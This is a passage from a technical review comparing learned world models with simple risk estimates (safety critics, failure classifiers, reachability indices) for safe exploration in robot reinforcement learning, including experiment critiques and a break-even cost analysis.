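|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 |
| Navigation 2 | 8,000 | 778 |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 |
| Maze from images | 20,000 | 3,466 |
| Lifting a block without toppling others | 20,000 | 363 |
| The same with a moving obstacle | 20,000 | 896 |
| Real surgical robot, avoiding obstacles | 6,000 | 649 |

These violations harmed nothing in the simulated tasks. On the real robot, Thananjeyan and colleagues deliberately steered the arm towards the nearest obstacle to collect them. In the first block-lifting task, 1,000 transitions were enough for good performance. If violations were as common in that smaller set as in the full set, it contained only about 18. Performance dropped considerably with fewer transitions, and was much worse without any pre-training on the records. Leaving out the later updates during the task reduced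 performance much less, so the early violations are hard to replace.

Tuning also requires training runs that are easy to overlook. Thomas and colleagues chose the critic's discount and risk threshold from three values each, giving up to nine combinations per task. For three of the model-free methods, they then tried four values of another setting, between 1 and 1,000. For one of these methods, the best value was 1,000 on two robots and 1 on the other two. For SMBPO they chose only the horizon, from two values, although it also used many settings that earlier work on MBPO had already tuned. The published violation totals cover only the final runs, but on a physical robot every rejected setting would have caused falls too.

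The discount $\gamma$ and the threshold $\epsilon$ together determine how early the critic can give a warning. It values a failure that is certain to happen in $k$ steps at $\gamma^k$, so it reports danger only if $\gamma^k > \epsilon$. The tuned values in the SMBPO comparison imply these safety horizons:

| Simulated robot | Discount | Threshold | Earliest warning of a certain failure |
|---|---|---|---|
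| Hopper | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 steps |
| Cheetah | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2 steps |
| Ant | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 steps |
| Humanoid | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 step |

None of the available combinations of discount and threshold would have let the safety critic look more than four steps ahead, while SMBPO looked ten steps ahead. Safety critics can look further with other settings. Thananjeyan and colleagues used a discount of 0.85 and a threshold of 0.25 in their block-lifting task with a moving obstacle, which gives eight steps. But they found that too high a discount spreads the warning over so many states that the critic can no longer separate safe states from unsafe ones.

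The steps-to-cost network avoids the discount but has its own settings, including the horizon, bin width, buffer size and learning rate. Frequent updates made training unstable with algorithms that reuse old data, so Mani and colleagues had to use an update interval of 20,000 for those algorithms, compared with 100 for the others. Every update also changes the policy's input.

A risk index used for handovers also needs a backup policy that works. Thananjeyan and colleagues measured what share of Recovery RL's violations happened while the recovery policy was already in control. In the first block-lifting task it was 95% or more. The critic had triggered the handover, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy couldn't prevent the accident, and a better critic might not have helped much. On the surgical robot the share was 0%, so the critic had missed every violation and a better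 recovery policy would not have helped.

In both block-lifting tasks, a recovery policy that planned with a dynamics model did much better than one without a model. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning makes up for errors in the critic. Someone who chooses a risk index to avoid learning a model may therefore still need one for recovery.

An index can go out of date when the hazard changes, as happened to Mani and colleagues' frozen steps-to-cost network in a new task. If an engineer adds a forbidden zone to a room, SMBPO's failure test needs one new line of code, and the policy can relearn from rollouts simulated by the model, as long as the model is accurate near the zone. With an index, a program can relabel old recordings, but this helps only if the agent has already been to the zone. When the robot changes, such as when a motor wears out, both methods need new data.

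### A break-even rule

These costs have different units, so comparing them requires prices. A learned model is worth having if

$$c_v\,\Delta V + c_s\,\Delta N > c_g\,\Delta G + K$$

where $\Delta V$ is the number of violations it saves, $\Delta N$ the number of real steps it saves, $\Delta G$ the extra hours of computing, and $c_v$, $c_s$ and $c_g$ are the prices of one of each. $K$ is the extra work of building the model and the failure test. The prices below are invented for illustration. The extra computing is 72 hours, as if the alternative needed none, which favours the index.

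A violation in a simulator does no damage, so $c_v = 0$. Suppose the simulator runs 1,000 steps per second on the same computer that would train the model. In 72 hours it produces 259 million steps, and the model would have to save at least that many to break even, even with $K = 0$. SPOWL's whole training run had only five million steps, which such a simulator produces in 83 minutes, so a model would be far from worthwhile. If the simulator ran only ten steps per second, the break-even point would fall to 2.6 million steps, and a model could be worthwhile.

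Now take a physical robot that acts 20 times per second while a person watches for $50 an hour. A fall costs $10 in wear and in the time to set the robot upright, an hour on a graphics card costs $1, and the extra engineering costs $1,000. If the model saves 100,000 steps, that is 1.4 hours of supervision, or $69. The number of falls it must save is

$$\Delta V > \frac{72 + 1{,}000 - 69}{10} \approx 100$$

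If a fall costs $500 because it tends to break a leg, the break-even number is only two or three falls. Tuning can also change the result. If someone tries nine settings of a safety critic on the robot and each run has 20 falls, the eight rejected runs add 160 falls, which is more than the break-even number when a fall costs $10. Tuning the critic in a simulator would avoid these falls if the settings also work on the robot.

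Computing makes up only about 7% of the model's cost in the robot example. If computing were free, the break-even point would drop from about 100 falls to 93.

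## Experiments that compare models with simple risk estimates

The break-even rule requires a value for $\Delta V$, the number of violations that a learned model prevents. Several research groups have tested methods with and without a model on the same tasks, and most report far fewer violations with a model. But they usually compare two complete algorithms that differ in several ways, so part of the reduction may come from something other than the model.

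### One kind of critic, two ways to recover

Thananjeyan and colleagues came closest to changing only one part. They built Recovery RL in two versions. In both, the safety critic decides when to hand over control, and it starts from the same recorded violations. The model-free version hands over to a recovery network, which learns to choose actions that the critic rates as safe. The model-based version hands over to a planner, which looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest total risk

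$$\sum_{i=0}^{H} Q(\hat s_{t+i}, a_{t+i})$$

where $Q$ is the critic's estimate, $\hat s$ are the predicted states and $H$ is the planning horizon, between 5 and 15 steps.

They ran each version with ten random seeds on six simulated tasks. The score was the cumulative number of successes plus 1, divided by the cumulative number of violations plus 1. In two navigation tasks and two mazes, one of them seen only through images, both versions clearly beat five earlier methods. All five were model-free, and four of them used the same pretrained critic to penalise or filter the policy. So in these tasks, using the critic better was enough to beat them without a dynamics model.

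In the two block-lifting tasks, a simulated gripper had to lift a red block without toppling its neighbours, and in one of them it also had to avoid a moving arm. The model-based version again beat the earlier methods, but here, by contrast, it also did much better than the model-free version. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that the planner copes better with errors in the critic, and the formula may explain why. The recovery network relies on the critic's estimate for a single state and action, so one estimate that is far too low can mislead it. With a horizon of 15, the planner adds up 16 estimates. If their errors were independent, the error of the average would be a quarter as large as that of a single estimate. Errors at neighbouring states are usually similar, so the real benefit is smaller.

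But the two versions also used different critic settings in both of these tasks, as they did in the image-based maze. The table shows how early each critic could warn of a certain failure, and what share of the violations happened after the handover:

| Task | Earliest warning, model-free | Earliest warning, model-based | Violations during recovery, model-free | Violations during recovery, model-based |
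|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 2 steps | 2 steps | 83% | 86% |
| Maze from images | 5 steps | 5 steps | 72% | 58% |
| Lifting a block | 4 steps | 6 steps | 95% | 98% |
| Lifting a block, moving arm | 6 steps | 8 steps | 55% | 27% |

In the image-based maze, the different settings gave the same warning time. In both block-lifting tasks, however, the planner could take control two steps earlier than the recovery network, which may explain some of its advantage. But Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned their algorithms for the best score, so earlier warnings may not have helped the recovery network. Running the model-free version with the planner's settings would help decide between these explanations. The training schedules also differed, with the recovery network learning after every step and the dynamics model only at the end of each episode.

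The last two columns fit the view that the planner is better at recovering, at least in the moving-arm task. Only 27% of the remaining violations in that task happened while the planner was in control, so most were dangers that the critic had missed. However, both columns report shares, which can fall because other violations became more common, even if the planner recovers no better.

Very different runs can get almost the same score. A run with 400 successes and 19 violations scores 20.1, and a run with 40 successes and one violation scores 20.5. The second run is much better if every violation breaks the robot, but the first is better if the aim is to lift blocks. The score also doubles when a run goes from one violation to none. Recovery RL completed the task with the moving arm less often than the best competing method.

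Thananjeyan and colleagues tested only the model-free version on the real surgical robot, in three runs. It scored about three times as high as the next best method, but the experiment can't show whether a planner would have done better.

### Ten imagined steps against four critics

Thomas and colleagues compared SMBPO, which trains its policy on ten-step rollouts from a learned model, with four model-free methods: the model-free version of Recovery RL; SQRL, which filters out risky actions; and LR and RCPO, which use the critic's estimate as a penalty. They ran each method with five seeds on the simulated robots Hopper, Cheetah, Ant and Humanoid. SMBPO earned similar or higher returns with far fewer violations. The paper plots return against total violations but does not give a table of totals.

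Such a large gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the model was not SMBPO's only advantage. SMBPO could also check any imagined state against the engineer's definition of a fall, whereas the other four methods learned about falls only when the robot fell. A critic could use some of this knowledge too, if it were trained to rate computer-generated fallen postures as failures before the robot had ever fallen. It would still have to learn from experience which upright states lead to those postures.

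The critics' settings also meant that they could detect an inevitable fall only one to three steps ahead. Nobody knows how much of its lead SMBPO would have kept against a critic that could detect danger eight steps ahead, as one of Recovery RL's could in the task with the moving arm.

Both papers tuned the critic's discount and threshold for Recovery RL, then used the same values for the other critic-based methods. One advantage is that all of these methods used the same kind of critic. But a threshold that works well for handing control to a recovery policy may not suit a filter, which has to find an acceptable action among the task policy's own proposals.

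Thomas and colleagues also do not say whether they gave Recovery RL and SQRL recorded failures, though they note that both methods were designed to start from such data. In its original experiments, Recovery RL did much worse without recorded failures, although 1,000 of the 20,000 transitions supplied were enough in the simpler block-lifting task. If Thomas and colleagues supplied none, both methods lacked data they depend on. Otherwise, a fair total of violations would include those in the recorded data.

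The experiment also left out the model-based version of Recovery RL, which did better than the model-free version in the block-lifting tasks. It therefore compares a method that uses a model with critics that don't, and doesn't show whether a model helps more in training the policy or in steering the robot away from danger.

### A classifier that matched the model

The strongest result for a simple risk estimate comes from Zhang and Guo, who tested their classifier against SMBPO on the same four robots. The classifier predicts the chance that a state and action lead to a failure. Each method had three runs of a million steps. The classifier did better than SMBPO on Hopper and Humanoid and slightly worse on Ant and Cheetah, where it needed more examples of failure at the start. Both methods did far better than LR and RCPO.

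Three runs are too few to settle a close contest. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\Delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment needs roughly

$$n \approx 2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs per method, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. Suppose violation totals vary by 30% of their average. Three runs can then reliably detect only a difference of about 70%, and five runs one of about 53%. That is adequate for SMBPO's lead over the four critics. It is not adequate for ranking the classifier and SMBPO on any one robot.

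The way violations were counted also favours the classifier. Its training program, unlike SMBPO's, stops an episode when the predicted risk exceeds 0.9, and a stopped episode adds nothing to the total. If the predictions were accurate, at least 90 of every 100 stopped episodes would have ended in a fall. The published pseudocode trains the classifier on the last step before each failure, so the program may often stop an episode when the fall is already unavoidable, which removes the fall from the count without preventing it.

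A fairer comparison would report these stops alongside the violations, or give SMBPO the same emergency stop. Since Zhang and Guo do not report how often the program stopped an episode, their result could mean either that the classifier explores as safely as a model does or that it is good at detecting when an episode needs to be stopped.

They scored each method on each robot by dividing its return (as a share of the maximum) by its number of violations, then averaged the scores over the four robots. That average can depend almost entirely on one robot. For example, if a method earns 80% of the maximum return on every robot, with 10 violations on one and 400 on each of the others, the first robot contributes 93% of its average score.

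The large lead over LR and RCPO is weaker evidence than it looks because Zhang and Guo switched off both methods' pretraining on recorded failures. That is fair to a classifier that starts without such records, but it meant that the critics in LR and RCPO had to learn entirely from their own failures. The comparison also omits Recovery RL and SQRL.

### Newer world models on a common benchmark

Later comparisons mostly use the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark. The model-free methods they test are usually constrained learners such as CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, which adjust the policy to keep total cost within a limit. Few include a critic that hands over control or a classifier that predicts failure.

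Huang and colleagues tested SafeDreamer against several of these learners in two tasks with simple sensor readings, with five runs each. The model-free methods reduced their costs but earned little reward, and SafeDreamer did better on both. A second model-based method stopped gaining reward once its costs were low, so a learned model did not guarantee success.

The fullest set of numbers is in the SPOWL paper. Latyshev and colleagues trained every method for five million steps in seven tasks. The table gives the final return, with the average cost per 1,000 training steps in brackets. The number after each model-free method is its cost limit per episode:

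| Task | SPOWL | SafeDreamer | PPO-Lagrangian (2) | CPO (25) | CVPO (25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals, point robot | 26.9 (13.3) | 12.0 (16.0) | 8.5 (22.2) | 19.2 (27.5) | 15.3 (29.6) |
| Goals, more hazards | 13.7 (28.0) | 5.2 (22.1) | 1.8 (39.7) | 3.2 (35.4) | 2.0 (39.1) |
| Pushing a box | 18.7 (10.3) | 12.5 (7.1) | 1.5 (12.3) | 2.4 (25.4) | 10.4 (25.3) |
| Pressing buttons | 10.0 (26.9) | 0.1 (15.9) | 0.2 (39.5) | 1.3 (33.6) | 10.1 (35.8) |
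| Goals, car | 31.3 (11.3) | 6.6 (12.7) | 3.5 (21.4) | 21.6 (32.1) | 20.2 (28.3) |
| Goals, Doggo | 19.0 (28.6) | 1.1 (26.0) | 0 (24.9) | 0 (22.4) | 0 (33.2) |
| Goals, Ant | 38.9 (27.5) | 0.2 (21.8) | 0.2 (22.0) | 0 (46.6) | 4.3 (59.8) |

SPOWL's advantage is much smaller during training than afterwards. In the first task, the four model-free setups (the fourth is PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of 25) had 1.7 to 2.7 times SPOWL's cost per episode during training, while their final policies had 9 to 21 times its cost. The training figures matter more for safe exploration, and a reader who saw only the final policies would greatly overestimate how much the model reduces cost during exploration.

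SPOWL and CVPO were most closely matched on the button task, where they ended with practically the same return. SPOWL's training cost was 25% lower, a difference of about 44,500 units over five million steps, or 8.9 per 1,000 steps. This reduction is meaningful, but much smaller than the tenfold difference in cost between the two final policies (5.4 against 53.6).

Even this pair had different cost targets. SPOWL aims for almost no cost, while CVPO was allowed a cost of 25 per episode and gained nothing by going lower. Only PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of 2 had a target similar to SPOWL's. Latyshev and colleagues conclude that this version was the worst in both reward and safety, but their results don't support the claim about safety. Its training cost was lower than that of the version with a limit of 25 in six of the seven tasks. The stricter limit reduced its reward, however, and in three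 tasks its final policy still exceeded a cost of 25.

Model-free methods had returns between 0 and 5.1 on the Ant and Doggo tasks, compared with 38.9 and 19.0 for SPOWL. The paper describes these methods as having successfully learned both tasks, but returns this low are hard to call success. A robot that never learned to walk is also a poor baseline for comparing safety. On Doggo, CPO had a lower training cost than SPOWL, but its return was zero.

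SafeDreamer's results depend heavily on who ran it. Huang and colleagues found that it earned more reward than the model-free methods with the point robot. In the same task, Latyshev and colleagues measured a return of 12.0, lower than three of their four model-free setups. The two tests may have used different limits, versions and training lengths, but a method's designers also usually know best how to make it work. In every comparison in this section, the people who proposed the method that won or tied also chose the settings for its rivals or ran the rivals' code.

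### Holding the model fixed

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* contains a cleaner experiment on a different question. SOOPER's three main rivals use the same model-based architecture and start from the same cautious prior policy, but they differ in how they keep the agent safe. Two are standard constrained learners, and the third, SAILR, hands over to a backup policy. The paper reports the largest cost recorded at any point in training, over five tasks with five seeds each. This measure shows high costs early in training, which an average over the run can hide.

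SOOPER stayed within its limit in all five tasks and did at least as well as any rival that also stayed within the limit. Some rivals with the same kind of learned model did not manage this, so the safety mechanism matters even when every agent has a model. The experiment can't say what happens without one. (Each recorded cost is itself an average over 128 trajectories, so single trajectories may have gone over the limit.)

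The ActSafe tests described earlier have the same limitation. In those tests, As and colleagues removed the pessimism or replaced the solver, but the agent always kept its world model. The results support being cautious about a model's predictions, but they are not evidence that a model beats a critic or a classifier.

None of these experiments compares a model alone with a risk index alone. The Recovery RL experiment still comes closest, but both of its versions have a critic, so it compares a risk index alone with a risk index plus a model. SPOWL and SafeDreamer also combine the two, since both learn a safety critic and use it to judge what happens after their short rollouts. When the model-based method does better in these experiments, it is therefore usually a model combined with an index.

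### What an equal-computing test would look like

None of these comparisons between the families holds computation equal. Latyshev and colleagues, like Zhang and Guo, gave each method the same number of steps in the environment, which makes sense if robot steps are the scarce resource. But a model-based learner does far more calculation per step. SMBPO took 72 hours to train, and no training times are available for the methods it was compared with.

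A model-free method could also use extra computing time. It could update its critic more often, train a larger ensemble of critics and act on the most pessimistic one, or replay old failures many times. This might narrow the gap, but it might also do harm, because a critic trained too long on a few hundred failures can memorise them and give wrong estimates for everything else. We can't calculate which effect is larger.

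A suitable experiment would use the same four robots, the same underlying learner and the same initial data for four agents:

- a safety critic with its usual training schedule
- a safety critic with a larger ensemble and more updates, up to 72 hours on a graphics card
- a dynamics model with 72 hours and a failure detector learned only from failures the agent has experienced
- a dynamics model with 72 hours and the engineer's definition of failure

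Comparing the two critics would show the effect of computing time alone. The long-running critic and the model with a learned detector have the same computing time and information, so the difference between their results would show the value of the model. Comparing the two models would show the value of the engineer's definition.

Someone other than the inventors should tune all four agents, with the same number of trial runs for each and a range of discount factors that allows the critics a horizon of at least ten steps. Each agent's violation total should include violations from the initial data and the trial runs. If a program stops an episode early, the stop should be counted separately.

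With the 30% spread assumed above, detecting a 25% reduction in violations would take about 23 runs per agent on each robot. For the three agents that use 72 hours per run, that is just under 20,000 hours on a graphics card, or about $20,000 at the break-even example's price of a dollar an hour. Detecting a 50% reduction would take only six runs per agent on each robot and cost about $5,000.

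## When one number per state is enough and when it is not

Until someone runs such a test, the choice between a learned model and a simple risk index has to rest partly on argument. The case for the index goes like this:

- A safety decision is a yes or a no, so it needs only a risk estimate and a threshold.
- Most dangers show a few steps ahead.
- Risk depends mainly on the state, whatever policy the agent follows.
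- An agent that predicts whole futures therefore does far more work than the decision requires.

Geibel and Wysotzki want a user to set a limit on the probability of failure. Mani and colleagues use a short safety horizon because they assume that near-term safety matters most. They give driving in the wrong lane of a two-lane road as an example of a state that is unsafe under any policy. Thomas and colleagues agree that danger usually shows early, but conclude that this favours a learned model, which then only has to be accurate for a few steps. Early warning signs therefore make both a learned model and a single number per state easier to use, and don't favour either.

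### A car that has to stop

A car whose brakes slow it by $b = 8$ m/s every second needs $v^2/(2b)$ metres to stop from speed $v$. Suppose two cars are each 20 metres from an obstacle:

| Speed | Gap | Stopping distance | Gap minus stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 20 m | 25 m | −5 m |
| 10 m/s | 20 m | 6.25 m | 13.75 m |

The faster car will hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s even if it brakes fully now, while the slower one can stop easily. Both are the same distance from the obstacle, so no distance threshold can separate them. The time to impact at the current speed separates them (1 second against 2), but a safe threshold for it must change with speed, from 1.25 seconds at 20 m/s to 0.63 seconds at 10 m/s. For the measure in the last column, a threshold of zero works at every speed.

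The index replaces a simulation of the whole braking manoeuvre with one subtraction, which works only because someone has already solved the equations of motion. A good index has the dynamics built into it, so it goes wrong when the dynamics change. On a wet road where $b$ is 4, for example, a car at 15 m/s needs 28 metres to stop. With a 20-metre gap it will crash, but the dry-road formula still gives a margin of 5.9 metres.

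A program could also learn the boundary from recorded stops and crashes, without a formula, but its inputs would have to include speed. A single photograph shows the gap but not the speed, so no function of the photograph can tell the two cars apart. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) makes the same point about indices computed from a world model's internal state. These indices can use only the information the encoder keeps, and an encoder can predict its own next code well while discarding every unstable part of the system's motion.

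### The lowest achievable chance of failure

The car's index is a special case of a more general one. In an appendix on random systems, Thomas and colleagues define the lowest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state:

$$\mu^*(s,a) = \min_{\pi}\,P\big(\text{failure} \,\big|\, s, a, \text{ then } \pi\big), \qquad \nu^*(s) = \min_a \mu^*(s,a)$$

Without randomness, $\nu^*$ and $\mu^*$ are always either 0 or 1, and $\nu^*$ is 1 exactly in the unsafe and irrecoverable states. Wherever $\nu^*$ is 0, at least one action has $\mu^* = 0$. An agent that takes only such actions never fails, and it can choose freely among them to earn reward. Simulating the future would not make it any safer. For a fixed set of unsafe states, one number per state and action is therefore enough in principle.

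With randomness, a threshold on each action is not quite enough. Suppose a shortcut has a 1% chance of a crash and otherwise brings the agent back to a perfectly safe place. Its $\mu^*$ is 1%, so it passes a limit of 1% every time. After 100 uses, the chance of at least one crash is 63%. The remedy is to charge each action for the risk it adds beyond that of the safest action available:

$$P(\text{failure}) \le \nu^*(s_0) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \big(\mu^*(s_t,a_t) - \nu^*(s_t)\big)\Big]$$

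An agent that starts in a safe place with a total limit of 5% can take the shortcut five times. It still needs no simulation to decide, but it needs a running total as well as the index, much like the cost budget in SOOPER. If every policy eventually fails, the index also needs a discount or a time limit, as a safety critic does, because $\nu^*$ would otherwise be 1 in every state.

These numbers are hard to learn. Geibel and Wysotzki point out that a variant of Q-learning can find minimum-risk policies without a model. It uses the lowest estimate among the available actions rather than an average over the current policy's actions, which makes it sensitive to errors. If ten actions all have a true risk of 10% and the estimates scatter around it with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the lowest estimate averages about 5.4%. The updates then spread this underestimate to earlier states.

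The estimates also depend on which agent produced the training data. Nobody can learn from experience that a state is recoverable until some agent recovers from it, and a clumsy agent will crash from states that a better one would have survived. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes the opposite problem, where data from only a cautious safety policy make the estimates inaccurate for the task policy's actions, which the filter has to judge. The paper also shows that an index built on a safe-or-unsafe classifier tends to jump between extremes, so it can't guide a gentle correction.

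### How much of the risk belongs to the state

The minimum risk $\nu^*$ depends only on the state, and any risk above it comes from the policy. For the car at 10 m/s with 20 metres to spare, $\nu^*$ is zero. A driver who looks away for 1.5 seconds covers 15 metres and can't stop in the remaining 5, because stopping takes 6.25. This driver's risk is 1, while an attentive driver's risk in the same state is 0, but at 20 m/s both would crash.

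One number per state is enough for states where failure is unavoidable and for states far from any hazard. It is least reliable for the states in between, where a filter has to make its decisions. Even driving in the wrong lane can be fairly safe, as when a driver briefly uses it to pass a parked truck on an empty road.

An index learned from many past policies, like Mani and colleagues' steps-to-cost model, is closer to an average over those policies than to the minimum. The average overstates the danger for an agent that has become more skilful. That matters less if the index is only an extra input to the policy, as in their method, because the policy can learn what a given value means for its current abilities. A fixed veto based on the same values would forbid too much.

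### Danger that shows late

With full braking, the faster car reaches the obstacle after 1.4 seconds, or 14 steps for a controller that acts ten times a second. A model rollout of ten steps ends with the car 4 metres from the obstacle and still moving at 12 m/s, so it contains no collision. A classifier trained to recognise "collision within ten steps" has the same blind spot if the cars in its data braked. Short lookahead and short-horizon labels both depend on danger showing soon. (The stopping-distance index would catch the problem at either end of the rollout. At the start it is 20 − 25 = −5, and after ten steps it is 4 − 9 = −5.)

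How early a learned index can warn of failure depends heavily on the labels it is trained on. Ju and colleagues compared their safety critic with Meng and colleagues' fall predictor and found that the predictor's output dropped sharply just before the failure, while the critic's changed gradually and gave earlier warning. The comparison is a little unfair, because Meng and colleagues designed their predictor to detect falls that were already unavoidable.

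Mani and colleagues admit that their model handles distant danger poorly, as on a long one-way track that leads to an unsafe state. If the track is 200 steps long and the safety horizon is 80, the model treats the first 120 states as safe, although the agent cannot avoid the unsafe state once it enters the track. Ordinary machines do get into such situations, though Mani and colleagues consider them untypical of robots and other high-risk agents. For example, a drone with a 20-minute battery that has flown straight out over open water for 11 minutes can no longer get home. It will crash nine minutes later, which is 5,400 steps at ten steps per second. With a discount of 0.99, a safety critic would give that crash a value of almost zero.

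A step-by-step model does no better, because its errors compound long before step 5,400. A coarse model that predicts the battery and position minute by minute would need only nine predictions. A simple index, the flying time left minus the time needed to get home, would also work. Methods with a short horizon therefore miss distant danger, whether or not they use a model. An index can still detect it, provided someone knows which quantities to compare.

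### First failures and new hazards

Thomas and colleagues' main argument for a model is that it can predict a kind of accident the agent has never had. This assumes that the model is accurate in places the agent has never been. That is plausible for a car described by position and speed, because the car moves near a wall much as it does anywhere else.

One number per state is less likely to be enough when the model learns from camera images. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained a world model on images of a simulated car, with no examples of the car entering one of two forbidden areas. When they used the model to predict what would happen if the car drove into that area, the predicted car jumped to a safe spot elsewhere. An index trained on such predictions would rate the dangerous action as safe. Seo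 and colleagues therefore count a prediction as a failure when disagreement within an ensemble exceeds a limit, which they set so that a chosen share of familiar transitions passes. They also used the method on a robot arm playing Jenga, where the training data leaves out most of the ways the tower can fall.

An agent doesn't always need a model of the future to treat unfamiliar states as dangerous. It can use García and Fernández's risk measure, which is based on a state's distance from remembered states. But the agent can't use this distance to distinguish an unfamiliar cliff from an unfamiliar meadow, which it could do with an accurate model and a list of unsafe states.

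A model is also more useful when the hazard changes, such as when a zone becomes forbidden. A program can query the same model with a new list of unsafe states, while a learned index usually needs retraining. The stopping-distance formula doesn't need retraining, because the gap is one of its inputs.

### An alarm does not choose the way out

A program can use one number per state to detect that its current plan is dangerous, but it needs more information to choose another plan. With an index that rates only states, it must first predict where each action leads, which takes at least a one-step model. An index that rates state-action pairs, such as a safety critic, gives one number per action, so the program can compare actions directly.

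How well the stopping-distance index measures risk also depends on which escapes are available. At 20 m/s and 20 metres from the obstacle, the car can't stop in time, but it has one second before impact if it keeps its speed. Steering with a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s² moves it 2 metres in that second, which may be enough to miss a narrow obstacle. The index value of −5 metres means only that braking will fail. Whether the car should swerve left or right depends on what is in the neighbouring lanes, which the index doesn't include.

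Good risk estimates for every action would be enough to choose safe ones, but they are hardest to learn for emergency manoeuvres, which agents rarely perform. A planner can partly compensate by checking several steps of each escape, which may be why Thananjeyan and colleagues' planner recovered better than their model-free policy in the block-lifting tasks.

### Model errors that change a decision

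A model trained to predict everything well may still be poor at the one prediction a safety decision depends on. *Towards Safe World Models* cites research in which better one-step predictions did not reliably lead to better control. It proposes looking for *decision-critical* errors, which change a safety-relevant result, such as whether a plan is acceptable or which plan is safest.

Suppose a model assumes that a car brakes at 8 m/s² when the real value is 7.6, an error of 5%. At 10 m/s with an obstacle 20 metres ahead, the error doesn't matter because the car stops in under 7 metres either way. At 17.5 m/s, the model predicts a stop after 19.1 metres, but the real car needs 20.1 and hits the obstacle. An average over all driving situations would hardly show the error, since most of the time it makes no difference to whether the car stops in time.

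One remedy, used in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026), is to train the model with extra weight on errors in the state variables that the safety constraints depend on. This makes the model more like an index of state risk, because someone has to decide in advance which variables matter.

### Training the index inside a model

The two approaches can also be combined, with a model that supplies the experience and an index that makes the decisions. The index usually comes from *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, a method from control theory for finding the states from which failure is unavoidable. It starts from a margin $\ell(s)$, which is negative in unsafe states and positive elsewhere, and computes

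$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}$$

where $f$ gives the next state. $V$ is the lowest margin still to come if the agent does its best from now on, so a negative value means that the agent is doomed. Hans and colleagues' 2008 safety function uses the same recursion with rewards in place of margins. For the braking car, if the margin is the remaining gap (negative beyond the obstacle), $V$ is exactly the gap minus the stopping distance.

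Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, compute this index in four steps:

1. Train a world model on recorded images and actions.
2. Train a classifier on labelled images to supply the margin.
3. Learn $V$ and a backup policy from imagined sequences.
4. At run time, let the world model predict one step for each proposed action, and hand over to the backup policy if $V$ is too low there.

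The long-range prediction happens during training, so the robot needs only one predicted step per decision. In a simulated car task, the index learned from images classified states almost as well as one that used the car's true position (an F1 score of 0.984 against 0.987). Its backup policy kept the car safe when starting from 240 of 250 states, compared with 246 for the index that used true position.

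In another simulation, a robot had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In one recorded failure, the classifier recognised the fallen blocks at step 28, but $V$ had already turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip. Nakamura and colleagues also trained a safety critic like the one in SQRL, using the same world model and the same failure classifier. These are the results over 50 runs each:

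| Filter | Lifted safely | Knocked over a block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL critic, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL critic, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Reachability index | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The difference between 20% and 28% is only four runs and could be chance. The last column is more informative, because halving the critic's threshold prevented three accidents but left the robot unable to finish most of its runs. A method that needs "only a threshold" can therefore still be hard to tune. The table includes only one threshold for the reachability index, so it can't show whether the index is less sensitive to that choice.

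The same method works on a real robot arm that picks up an open bag of sweets. With a task policy prone to spilling, the filter cut the number of runs with a spill from 11 out of 15 to 4, a reduction of 63.6%. But the world model had trained on 1,300 recordings, including 150 in which a person spilled sweets on purpose. Training the index in imagination avoids further accidents, but the world model still had to learn from real spills first.

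The model's mistakes carry over to an index trained this way. In the simulated car task, Nakamura and colleagues trained one world model on data without right turns, and the resulting index rated states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. That error makes the car too cautious. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) studied a more dangerous kind of error by adding a slippery zone where a simulated car moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data, which for a braking car would mean 2.25 times the stopping distance. Three filters trained in the world model's imagination all let the car crash. One of them was Seo and colleagues' method, in which the ensemble's predictions were wrong but still matched each other.

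Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with what the cameras show one step later. Their filter uses recent errors to draw a region around the next predicted state, large enough to cover most errors of that size, then searches the region and uses the lowest $V$ it finds. When the car entered the slippery zone, the errors jumped, and the backup policy took over in time. They also tested the filter on a real arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the camera images arrived late, it rescued twice as many failing throws as the best of the other filters. The search takes 40 milliseconds per step instead of about 18, which is still fast enough for a robot that acts 15 times a second. However, the method reacts only after a prediction has gone wrong, so it can't prevent an accident that follows immediately from the first error.

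Hybrids can also cope with changed hazards. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) gives the index a second input, an image of the situation to avoid. During training in the world model, any recorded image can serve as this input, so the index learns about many possible hazards at once. On a simulated car, it classified states nearly as well as an index trained for a single obstacle (94.2% balanced accuracy against 96.5%). On a real robot arm that sweeps objects across a table, it also recognised a forbidden region that lay between two others and was missed by the separate indices trained for those two. A user can therefore change the hazard without retraining, but only to something that resembles an image from the world model's training data.

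*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) also combines a world model with a learned safety index. A planner searches for rewarding actions in the model, and the index constrains every plan. Because the planner applies this constraint to predicted states, a wrong prediction can still lead the robot into a failure that the index would have flagged from the true state.
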